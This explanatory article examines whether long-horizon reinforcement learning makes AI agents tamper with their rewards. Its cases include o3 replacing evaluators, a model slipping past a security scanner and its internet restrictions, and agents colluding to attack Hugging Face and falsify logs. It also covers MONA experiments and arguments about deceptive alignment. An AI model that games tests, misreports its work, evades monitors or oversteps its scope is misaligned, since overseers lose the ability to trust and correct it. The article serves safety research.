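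Suppose that step-by-step training has already reduced tampering from 20% to 1%, and developers then switch to whole-task training. If each update moves the log-odds by the full amount of the pull, the agent takes about 360 updates to reach 50% tampering, compared with about 22 if it had started at 20%. The earlier training delays the rise in tampering, but whole-task training pulls the agent towards tampering from the first update.

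### How long good habits can hold

A low rate of tampering provides less protection when an agent makes many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of tampering, a group of 64 attempts has about a 47% chance of including at least one case. If the chance is one in 10,000, a single group of 64 would probably include none, but 1,000 such groups would include about six cases on average.

GRPO can also give a rare success a large advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. If one attempt in 64 tampers and earns 1.8 while all the others earn 1.5, its advantage is about 7.9, and each of the others gets about −0.13. The size of the gain cancels out, so tampering that earned only 0.003 extra would have the same advantage. On real tasks, honest attempts also earn different rewards, which increases the standard deviation and weakens this effect. *GLM-5* gives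 this formula for its reasoning stage, with groups of 32.

If an agent never tampers in any of its training attempts, training has no tampering to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* makes the general point that reinforcement learning can learn only when attempts differ. A habit of not tampering would therefore survive, at least against this direct pressure, if it were strong enough to prevent tampering in every attempt. But long tasks also reward persistence and trying another approach when the first one fails, and these tendencies might lead an agent to tamper for the first time.

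Some developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this penalty as a way to prevent reward hacking that also reduces exploration. The penalty can make the effects of earlier training last. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, an extra reward of 0.3 for tampering multiplies the odds of tampering by e^(0.3/β), which is about 20 when β is 0.1. An agent that began by tampering 1% of the time would end at about 17%, while one that began at 20% would end at about 83%. The reward favours tampering in both cases, but the agent with the better habit remains much more honest. GLM-5's developers removed this penalty in the reasoning stage to make the model improve faster.

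### What else earlier training contributes

Earlier training can also make tampering easier to find. An agent that began with random moves would have to discover it by chance, whereas a pretrained model has been trained on text about software tests, human raters and ways to fool both. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that models which understand their own situation will use that knowledge to hack badly specified rewards. Michael Cohen said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that predicting human text may require more ability than the text displays, and that retraining the model towards another objective might bring out that ability.

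Pretraining works against the habits that single-reply training instils, because it can teach a model how to tamper. A model that rarely tampers because it was trained not to may still have this skill, so it wouldn't have to learn it if long-task training weakened the habit.

Developers also try to give models a character, for example by training them to be honest and considerate in thousands of different conversations. A character might last longer than a specific habit because it affects how the model responds to situations it has never seen. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, describes an experiment that supports this. Researchers gave a model documents about a fictional kind of AI that flatters the systems that score it, then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents. The model also acquired traits they had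 not trained. Hubinger hopes developers could spread good traits the same way, by training the ones that are easiest to check.

A character might not survive unchanged. The GLM-5 report says that training for one objective after another can gradually degrade abilities the model learned earlier, and its developers used distillation at the end to recover them. Although these were abilities rather than values, learned values could presumably fade with further training too. In a merger like DeepSeek-V4's, the final model learns mainly from whichever specialist suits the task, so it could behave like one specialist in conversation and like another when it works on software.

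Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a persistent character might pursue reward hacks because they fit that character, even if its reinforcement learning never encouraged them.

In an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra was sceptical that powerful models would refrain from doing whatever training rewards. She argued that anyone who expects this is claiming to know a specific way in which training consistently falls short of the best-scoring behaviour. She would want to see researchers correctly predict such shortfalls many times before relying on one. The two-step example offers a possible shortfall, since training can't directly strengthen what an agent never tries. But to rely on it, developers would have to know that tampering was absent from millions of attempts, including attempts where they wouldn't recognise it.

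### Does a loop of short-horizon calls amount to a long horizon?

A developer can also use a short-horizon model for a long task without training it further. A program repeatedly gives the model the goal and the current situation, then carries out the action the model proposes. According to *The Horizon Gap*, reliable work on long tasks depends increasingly on this program, although researchers find it hard to separate its contribution from the model's.

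Running for a long time doesn't by itself give an agent long-term aims. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that acts forever but always plans only N steps ahead. It never develops a new capability whose benefits would take more than N steps to arrive. A loop of calls would have the same limitation if each call aimed only at its own immediate result. The loop could still tamper if it came across an opportunity by accident and the benefit was immediate.

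Language models complicate this because a prompt can give them a long-term goal. A model that has learned to imitate people who plan far ahead can write a plan for running a shop for a year, and later calls to the model can carry it out, even though training never rewarded the results of such plans. If the plan involves tampering, the idea came from the model's training text or its reasoning about the goal, rather than from past rewards for tampering.

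Memory lets the loop learn from results. Suppose the program saves the score of each attempt at the two-step task along with the model's notes. In a later call, the model may read that easy tests led to higher totals and choose them on purpose. The notes then have some of the effect of training, although the model itself hasn't changed. A developer can at least read and delete the notes, which is much easier than finding and removing a learned behavior in a neural network.

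Selecting attempts by their results comes closer still to long-horizon training. If a program runs 64 attempts and keeps the one with the highest total, it will keep a tampered attempt whenever there is one. An agent that tampers in 1% of attempts would therefore deliver tampered work about 47% of the time, without any training or intent to deceive. Selection alone doesn't make the model more likely to tamper on its next attempt. But if developers train the next model on the kept attempts, they have built an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, and tampering can increase with every round.

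A model's short training horizon is therefore not enough to show that a system built from it is short-sighted. *Position* (2025) proposes that regulators look instead at the sequences of actions an AI agent can take on its own. That would cover loops like these, which a rule about training would miss.

### Is long-horizon training the main danger?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They defined these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. In his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen called agents trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning the central example of such agents in current research.

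The proposal rests on Cohen's earlier argument that an advanced agent would have a strong incentive to stop people from interfering with its reward. Testing is unlikely to reveal this, because a safe test would have to deceive the agent into thinking it could escape, and an agent that recognised the test would behave well until it was deployed. Cohen expects such tests could work for years and then fail on the first system able to recognise them. Cohen and colleagues also want strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents. Cohen would relax the rules if researchers learned how to make the agents safe.

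This case is about agents far more capable than the coding agent in the two-step example, and it depends on them pursuing reward. The definition of a long-term planning agent might also cover a loop that asks a chatbot to compare plans by their long-run success, even though nobody trained the chatbot on long tasks. Cohen described the chatbots of the time as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating people. That description fits less well once developers add large amounts of training on long tasks.

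Hubinger's argument concerns the goals that such training might create. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that outcome-based training on long tasks would be a catastrophic problem, which was higher than his estimates for pretraining or for harmful characters that training brings out by accident. He still considered it the most worrying possibility in November 2025. His argument has four steps:

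1. Training AI systems to influence the world over long periods, for example as chief executives, would be very profitable. Such tasks reward gaining resources and power.
2. Enough of this training would produce a coherent agent with long-term goals. A small amount mostly brings out a character the model could already imitate.
3. Most such agents would pretend to share their developers' aims during training, so that their own goals survived.
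4. Once an agent was pretending successfully, rewards based on results would no longer correct its goals, which could drift anywhere.

Tampering within a task requires much less than this. The agent that writes easy tests doesn't need goals that outlast the task. Such tampering would therefore support the simpler argument about incentives, but it wouldn't show whether Hubinger's last three steps are correct.

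Hubinger wrote that developers had not yet done much training of the kind he feared. The 2026 technical reports describe a great deal of training on long tasks. GLM-5's developers, for instance, built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments. But repairing software or searching the web is still a smaller task than running a company for a year. Hubinger's example of where training is heading is Vending-Bench, a test in which a model has to run a business profitably over a long period. He argues that training on something similar would select for self-preservation and the pursuit of influence.

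Critics mainly dispute the third step. Even if most conceivable agents with long-term goals would deceive their developers, developers don't choose among them at random. They start with a model that learned from human writing, and they can teach it to accept correction before it becomes a capable planner. It might then go on accepting correction, much as people keep scruples that cost them money. Critics also dispute that training is guided only by results, because developers can read a model's reasoning and check its internal workings for signs of deception.

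How well this reply works depends on how much reward the model loses by having scruples. In the two-step example, a model that refuses to tamper gets 0.3 points less on every task. If it still tampers in some attempts and nobody notices, training keeps reinforcing the tampering. The scruples are safer if developers can catch enough tampering to remove the 0.3-point advantage, or if the model never tampers in the first place. Hubinger's worry is greatest where neither is possible because the task itself rewards seeking power and the model can't do well without it.

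Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, AI safety researcher David Dalrymple says they are more aligned than he anticipated. Jan Leike of Anthropic replies in the same article that researchers have so far been working "on easy mode", with models that aren't really superhuman. To study the problem before it arises in ordinary products, Hubinger wants to train models on long tasks that might produce it and observe which goals they acquire.

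## What have systems trained on long tasks done?

AI systems trained on long tasks have altered the code that scores them, searched for hidden answers and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company's servers, apparently to learn how a test scored their work. The incentive argument predicts such behaviour after long-horizon training. But these systems are also more capable than older ones, have more tools and work for longer without supervision, so the training horizon is only one possible cause.

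### Reward hacking that spreads

Controlled experiments have examined whether a model that learns to hack its reward then misbehaves elsewhere. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), where the model learned to hack in coding environments of the kind Anthropic uses to train its products. This setup is closer to ordinary practice than that of Denison and colleagues, who designed their environments to reward cheating.

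Researchers have tried several ways to stop hacking from having these wider effects. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. A model that hacks on request may learn less about breaking rules than one that hacks against its instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives the wording of two such prompts. In both, developers tell the model that it is being trained with reinforcement learning and that some of its environments may have weaknesses, then describe known hacks. In one, they also ask the model to hack whenever it can, because this helps them find the weak environments, and say that hacking counts as aligned behaviour in this case.

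The same paper reports that a different remedy, training the model on artificial documents, does not prevent the wider misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misalignment, so that a model behaves well until something in its situation triggers the bad behaviour.

A model can learn to hack in this way without a long horizon. The first hack described in the *Shallow Beliefs* prompts is to write a program that ends before the tests can find an error. This is tampering because it stops the tests from working. The model can do it in a single reply, so training that scored each reply separately would reinforce it just as training on a long task would. A shorter horizon would therefore protect against the wider effects only when the hack takes several steps.

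### Cheating on METR's tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming and AI research tasks. In one case, when asked to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already computed. It also prevented the system from measuring the program's true running time. In another case, it changed the test for equality so that any answer would match the correct one. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always gave full marks. Copying the stored answer was reward hacking without tampering, but the other acts all interfered with the scoring.

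METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function, because the tasks were harder, or because a different program was running the model. The training horizon can't explain the gap, because both rates come from the same model.

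These figures may be too low. METR inspected runs with suspiciously high scores and used another language model to flag suspicious behaviour. When it tried both methods on an older model, each found cases that the other missed.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of the hacking. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to copy the stored answer adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On a different task, o3 planned to hack in most runs, and telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It planned to hack in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose work had real-world consequences, although METR thinks o3 could probably tell that the scenario was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money by scoring well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way, though they had easier ways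 to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

METR's tests gave o3 no reward, so it gained nothing by cheating on them. METR presumes that o3 learned to cheat during training and kept doing it on tests that resembled its training tasks. On a task about programming contests, o3 often tried to read answers that it assumed were available, though nobody had supplied any. This supports METR's explanation because it looks more like a habit than a response to an opportunity.

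A year later, cheating made it impossible for METR to measure a model's ability reliably. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
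|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the longer tasks, which means the model had cheated in every attempt at them. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. The estimates measure how long the tasks take people, so they can't be used to infer the horizon OpenAI used in training.

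The examples METR gives are reward hacking but not tampering. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. The second is multi-step reward hacking, because what the model learns from one submission can only help with a later one.

METR warns that the prompts and exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

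A lower rate of cheating in a later model wouldn't necessarily mean the problem had gone away. In 2025, METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggested that developers use the monitor's findings to fix the scoring instead. METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved this way much less.

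### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, and it succeeded. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access and then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. The model overstepped its scope but didn't hack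 its reward, because the improvement was real and OpenAI doesn't mention any score that publishing it could have raised.

A second case was closer to reward hacking. While working on a problem that other systems had already solved, the model tried to get their private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. This was not tampering, because the model was trying to get an answer without changing how the evaluation worked.

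OpenAI attributes these incidents mainly to the model's persistence. But it also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. Some violations on long tasks may therefore happen because a model loses track of a restriction rather than because it has an incentive to break it.

OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something a user would never approve. When OpenAI recreated some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged all the misbehaviour they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, several processes had stopped responding, and the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to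 stop. The command timed out before it took effect. After these tests, OpenAI restored limited access to the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way.

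METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found they could leave messages for each other on a shared system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

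Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

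The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions and interfere with the grading. They attacked Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this was a more important motive than finding legitimate solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

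OpenAI emphasizes a different motive, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Both motives were probably present. Agents were asking each other for public material on OpenAI's tests before the attack began, which fits OpenAI's account. METR's account better explains why agents with impossible tasks joined in, and it is based on the written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts.

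The incident included all three kinds of behaviour. Generating flags without breaking into the target was reward hacking but not tampering. The projects to falsify records and interfere with the grading were attempted reward tampering. Breaking into Hugging Face overstepped the agents' scope. The break-in didn't change any agent's score, but the agents were looking for information that would help them tamper.

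The agents learned to falsify some records of their actions, but they did not find a general way to fool the scorer between 7 and 13 July, the period METR focused on. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false entries.

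Some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. For instance, some volunteered to disable their own target programs to test whether easier versions would load in their place. If no easier version loaded, they would almost certainly fail their tasks. An agent that cared only about the reward in its own episode would have no reason to do this.

The sacrifices don't show that the agents had long-term goals. Many of the volunteers had little time left when other agents recruited them, or were told by other agents that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would reject their work anyway. OpenAI also trains its models to work together using a collaboration tool, and believes that this habit spread to improvised channels. A habit of helping other agents would explain the sacrifices without the reasoning about identical copies described earlier.

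The same habit may explain why more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for several hours quickly joined the attack. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

METR's investigation had serious limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report.

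### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records for the origins of the attack. It found that agents had already begun leaving each other messages during training in May 2026, when some tasks depended on files the agents could not reach. It also found that training had rewarded agents for cheating and for going outside their tasks.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it found a way into the place where OpenAI stored the library and copied the code exactly. The copy earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. This was reward hacking but not tampering, because the agent did not change how the comparison worked.

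Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test version of a social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that it could take control of the computer, and did so to change the time on the post. It too received a positive reward, although it had overstepped its scope to produce the result the instructions asked for.

The second case resembles the example of the coding agent that writes easy tests. Searching the computer and taking control of it achieved nothing until the post showed the correct time. If OpenAI used the simple form of GRPO, the final reward also reinforced the search and the takeover, but there would have been no reason to reinforce them under step-by-step training. OpenAI doesn't explain how it divided the reward among the agent's actions, so a long horizon could have contributed, but the example doesn't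 establish that it did.

OpenAI also reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In most cases, agents found answers on public websites or in earlier versions of code. In one of the runs, agents increasingly probed parts of the computer system unrelated to their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

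These trends are better evidence about training than a single incident after training, because they show the behaviour increasing while OpenAI was rewarding at least some examples of it. But reinforcement may not be the only reason. An agent also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable agent can find more weaknesses even if it is no more inclined to look for them.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Its planned changes to reinforcement learning include rewards that discourage misbehaviour, broader training data and rules for when to intervene, but not a shorter horizon.

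### How much of this comes from the horizon?

A long training horizon would be the clearest explanation for behaviour that pays off only after several steps. Some of the behaviour described here does not need one:

| Behaviour | Could one-step training reinforce it? |
|---|---|
| o3 submits a program that replaces the evaluator | Yes, if the submission counts as one step |
| GPT-5.6 Sol uses an early submission to learn about hidden tests | Probably not, because the benefit comes with a later submission |
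| An agent takes control of a computer to change the time on a post | It could reinforce the final change, but not the search that made it possible |
| A long-running model publishes results against its instructions | Unclear, because no known reward depended on publishing |
| Agents attack a company to learn how a test scores them | Probably not, because any benefit would come much later |

Even the first case may depend on earlier steps, because o3 has to find the scoring code before replacing it. On RE-Bench, o3 could already see that code, so it needed less preparation to cheat. This is consistent with the much higher rate of cheating there, but so are METR's other explanations.

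How long an agent works is also different from its training horizon. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when given a larger reasoning allowance. A larger allowance should produce some increase even if nothing else about the agent changes, because a small chance of misbehaviour in each hour adds up over a long run. A model trained on single replies could show the same increase if a program kept it working for long enough.

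Impossible tasks also made a large difference. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model OpenAI tested. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could solve its task had less reason to look for another way to succeed.

The agents' instructions may have mattered even more. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing OpenAI's simpler research set-up with the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce this behaviour by a factor of more than 100, without retraining the model. A long training horizon therefore doesn't make such behaviour inevitable, though the model might still have the same tendency in other settings.

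Comparing the two models in the attack looks more promising, although the available figures are not rates of misbehaviour. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as similar in scale, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But if OpenAI launched many more agents with the internal model, most of the agents in the attack would have run on it even if each was no more likely to join.

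The two models may also have had different experiences in training. OpenAI says the internal model was in training when agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet, so it may have learned to look for both, regardless of its horizon. OpenAI removed some details of how it trained and used the model from METR's report, and METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

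To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model with different horizons but the same tasks, tools and opportunities to tamper. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such a comparison for the models described here. Williams and colleagues tried to lengthen the horizon, but the results were inconclusive.

Such an experiment would be difficult with long tasks because the reward often comes only at the end, so a copy with a horizon of one step would learn very little. If the researchers added a reward for each step, they would have to give it to both copies so that the copies differed only in their horizons. The short-horizon copy might also tamper less because it had become less capable. They could check this by comparing copies that were equally good at the task, or by asking each copy to tamper and seeing whether it could. Farquhar and colleagues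 varied the horizon alone, but only in a small grid world.

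## Can a system trained on short horizons do long tasks safely?

A system trained on short horizons can do long tasks if somebody else supplies the foresight. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' method, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later, and training rewards the action immediately according to that judgement. MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking in three small experiments where ordinary reinforcement learning produced it. But the longest of those tasks lasted 50 moves in a grid world, and researchers disagree about whether an overseer could predict far enough ahead to train a highly capable system this way.

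### Rewarding approval instead of results

MONA builds on a 2014 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for approval-directed agents. These agents would take the actions that their overseer rated most highly, and the overseer would rate them without waiting to see the results. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed a related method called decoupled approval, in which the overseer rates one action while the agent carries out another, chosen independently. An action that corrupts the rating therefore gets no special credit. Farquhar and colleagues think decoupled approval has a similar aim to MONA but relies on stronger assumptions.

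Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the discounted sum of present and later rewards. MONA judges it by

r₀ + a₀

where r₀ is the reward for the present step and a₀ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. On a task that gives no reward until the end, the approval does almost all the work of guiding the agent.

In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues explain that training can give a system foresight through optimisation or through the reward. Optimisation provides foresight when the algorithm tries many sequences of actions and reinforces those that end well, whether or not anybody understands why they work. The reward provides it when a person predicts that an action will help and rewards it for that reason. MONA relies entirely on the reward for foresight, so training encourages only plans that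 make sense to the overseer.

To avoid actions that exploit a flawed reward, MONA also gives up brilliant actions that an overseer wouldn't recognize as good. The Go program AlphaGo made such a move in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards how good it was. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Rejecting it would have had no benefit in Go, because the program is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers want. But when the reward is flawed, a baffling move that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw, and people may not be able to tell which.

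This trade makes sense only if single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues argue that both are true, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage each can do. MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacking.

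The approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to. In the earlier two-step example, easy tests received less reward than thorough ones at the first step (0.8 against 1.0) but more in total (1.8 against 1.5). If the overseer waits for the program's score and uses it as approval for the tests, those totals become the rewards for the first step. Training still has a horizon of one step, but the overseer has passed the later reward back to the earlier action, so training again rewards tampering.

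This difference also separates MONA from much process supervision, which rewards each step of an agent's work. If training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward, and that process may include a hack.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six possible sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

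| How the overseer decides | What the agent can learn | How multi-step hacking can return |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Only steps that fit the overseer's own plan | Least likely to return, but the most restrictive method |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | Steps the overseer can see the point of but might not have thought of | The overseer mistakes the first step of a hack for a useful one |
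| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Steps that only the predictor understands | The predictor foresees a high reward and doesn't mention that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | Steps that lead the overseer to a high reward | The action nudges the overseer into completing a hack without noticing |
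| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the resulting reward | Almost anything that works in the simulator | The agent finds any hack that the simulator reproduces |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | Anything ordinary training would find | Exactly as in ordinary training |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness to be the right form of approval in many cases, because people can judge many plans they couldn't have devised. Their main experiments used this kind of approval.

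An overseer who predicts an action's effects can still use a lot of information. The agent can explain why it chose the action, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer. Another AI model can give an opinion, or a team can spend thousands of hours researching the likely effects. Slow methods like these can be practical because the overseer can give approval during training, when the agent doesn't have to respond in real time.

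More powerful forecasts aren't always safer, however. Suppose an overseer sets up a prediction market on how much reward an agent will eventually get. Traders who notice that the agent is preparing a hack can make money by betting on a high reward, and they have no reason to tell the overseer why they expect it. The overseer would then approve the first step of the hack because the market accurately predicts a high reward.

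### Extending the horizon by a few steps

Designers can choose a horizon between one step and the full length of the task. In M-step myopia, training sums the environment's rewards over a window of a few steps, whose length is set by M, and adds the overseer's approval of what the agent does next. The shortest window gives MONA, and a window as long as the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

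A short reward window works differently from a low discount factor. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a reward of 1,000 points ten steps away still adds about 1 point to an action's value, so a large enough reward can justify tampering. If the window covers only five steps, a reward ten steps away adds nothing directly, however large it is.

A reward beyond the agent's optimisation window can still affect its choices indirectly. Suppose the window covers the present step and the next one. At the next step, the window will have moved forward, and the agent may act for the sake of a reward one step further on. Its present choice has to take that future behaviour into account. Farquhar and colleagues say the results are hard to predict but probably less harmful than optimising for the distant reward directly.

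A longer horizon usually produces a more capable agent with more opportunity to hack, but Farquhar and colleagues show that this isn't always true. In one small example, an agent with a one-step horizon happens to choose the path that ends with a total reward of 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon chooses a different path and ends with −91. An agent can also begin a long hack by accident, if the preparation happens to earn reward within its horizon. It then needs to look ahead only far enough to finish. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that a short horizon rules out every long hack, although they think agents will rarely find one by accident.

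The size of each step matters as much as the number of steps. One turn of a conversation or one request to a website is a natural step, but designers may need a smaller one. Each step should be much too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage before anyone evaluates the step. Nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

### Writing tests before code

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning identical rewards and changed only whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions. Two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks.

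In the first of these, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another copy of Gemini scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500 others, and ran each method with ten random seeds. The model was already so good at such problems that training would have had little to improve, so they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think this may have affected the training in subtle ways.

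Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, when asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it used a program that returned a constant value. Models trained this way earned more reward than the MONA models but did much worse on high-quality tests they had never seen.

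The MONA models kept improving on the unseen tests. They also wrote easy tests during training, but the higher reward for the resulting program didn't reinforce writing them. Since the scorer didn't measure coverage, easy tests could earn as much at the first step as thorough ones. MONA therefore removed the incentive to write easy tests but didn't strongly reward writing thorough ones.

### Loan decisions

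In the loan experiment, the model summarised a fictional loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it in the summary. However, they built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A rewarded decision earned 1 point and any other lost 1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.4.

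Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above that limit, even though the monitor hardly ever penalised them. To check why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary models then scored far worse, which shows that their decisions depended on nationality. The change made no difference to the MONA models, which had scored close to the best result possible without using nationality. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds.

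The researchers also tested whether this was really multi-step hacking. They gave the ordinary model's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and had the copy make the decisions. Early in the ordinary model's training, the copy did almost as well as the model, so most of the hack was in the summary. Later the model did considerably better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

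The loan experiment is better evidence about the horizon than about approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the results were similar. The monitor's approval evidently had little effect on the model, so the difference between the two methods came from the horizon.

The researchers then showed that a short horizon isn't enough if the approval depends on results. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which no longer learned, and used the reward for that model's decision as the summary's approval. The model in training therefore had no incentive to coordinate with its own later decision, but it could still raise its approval by influencing the frozen model. It learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide according to nationality, and its own loan decisions depended on nationality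 too. Multi-step hacking returned even though the model was still trained on one action at a time.

### Blocking a camera

The third experiment used a 4×4 grid in which an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each move. It could tamper with its reward by interfering with this sensor. To do so, it had to block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first box.

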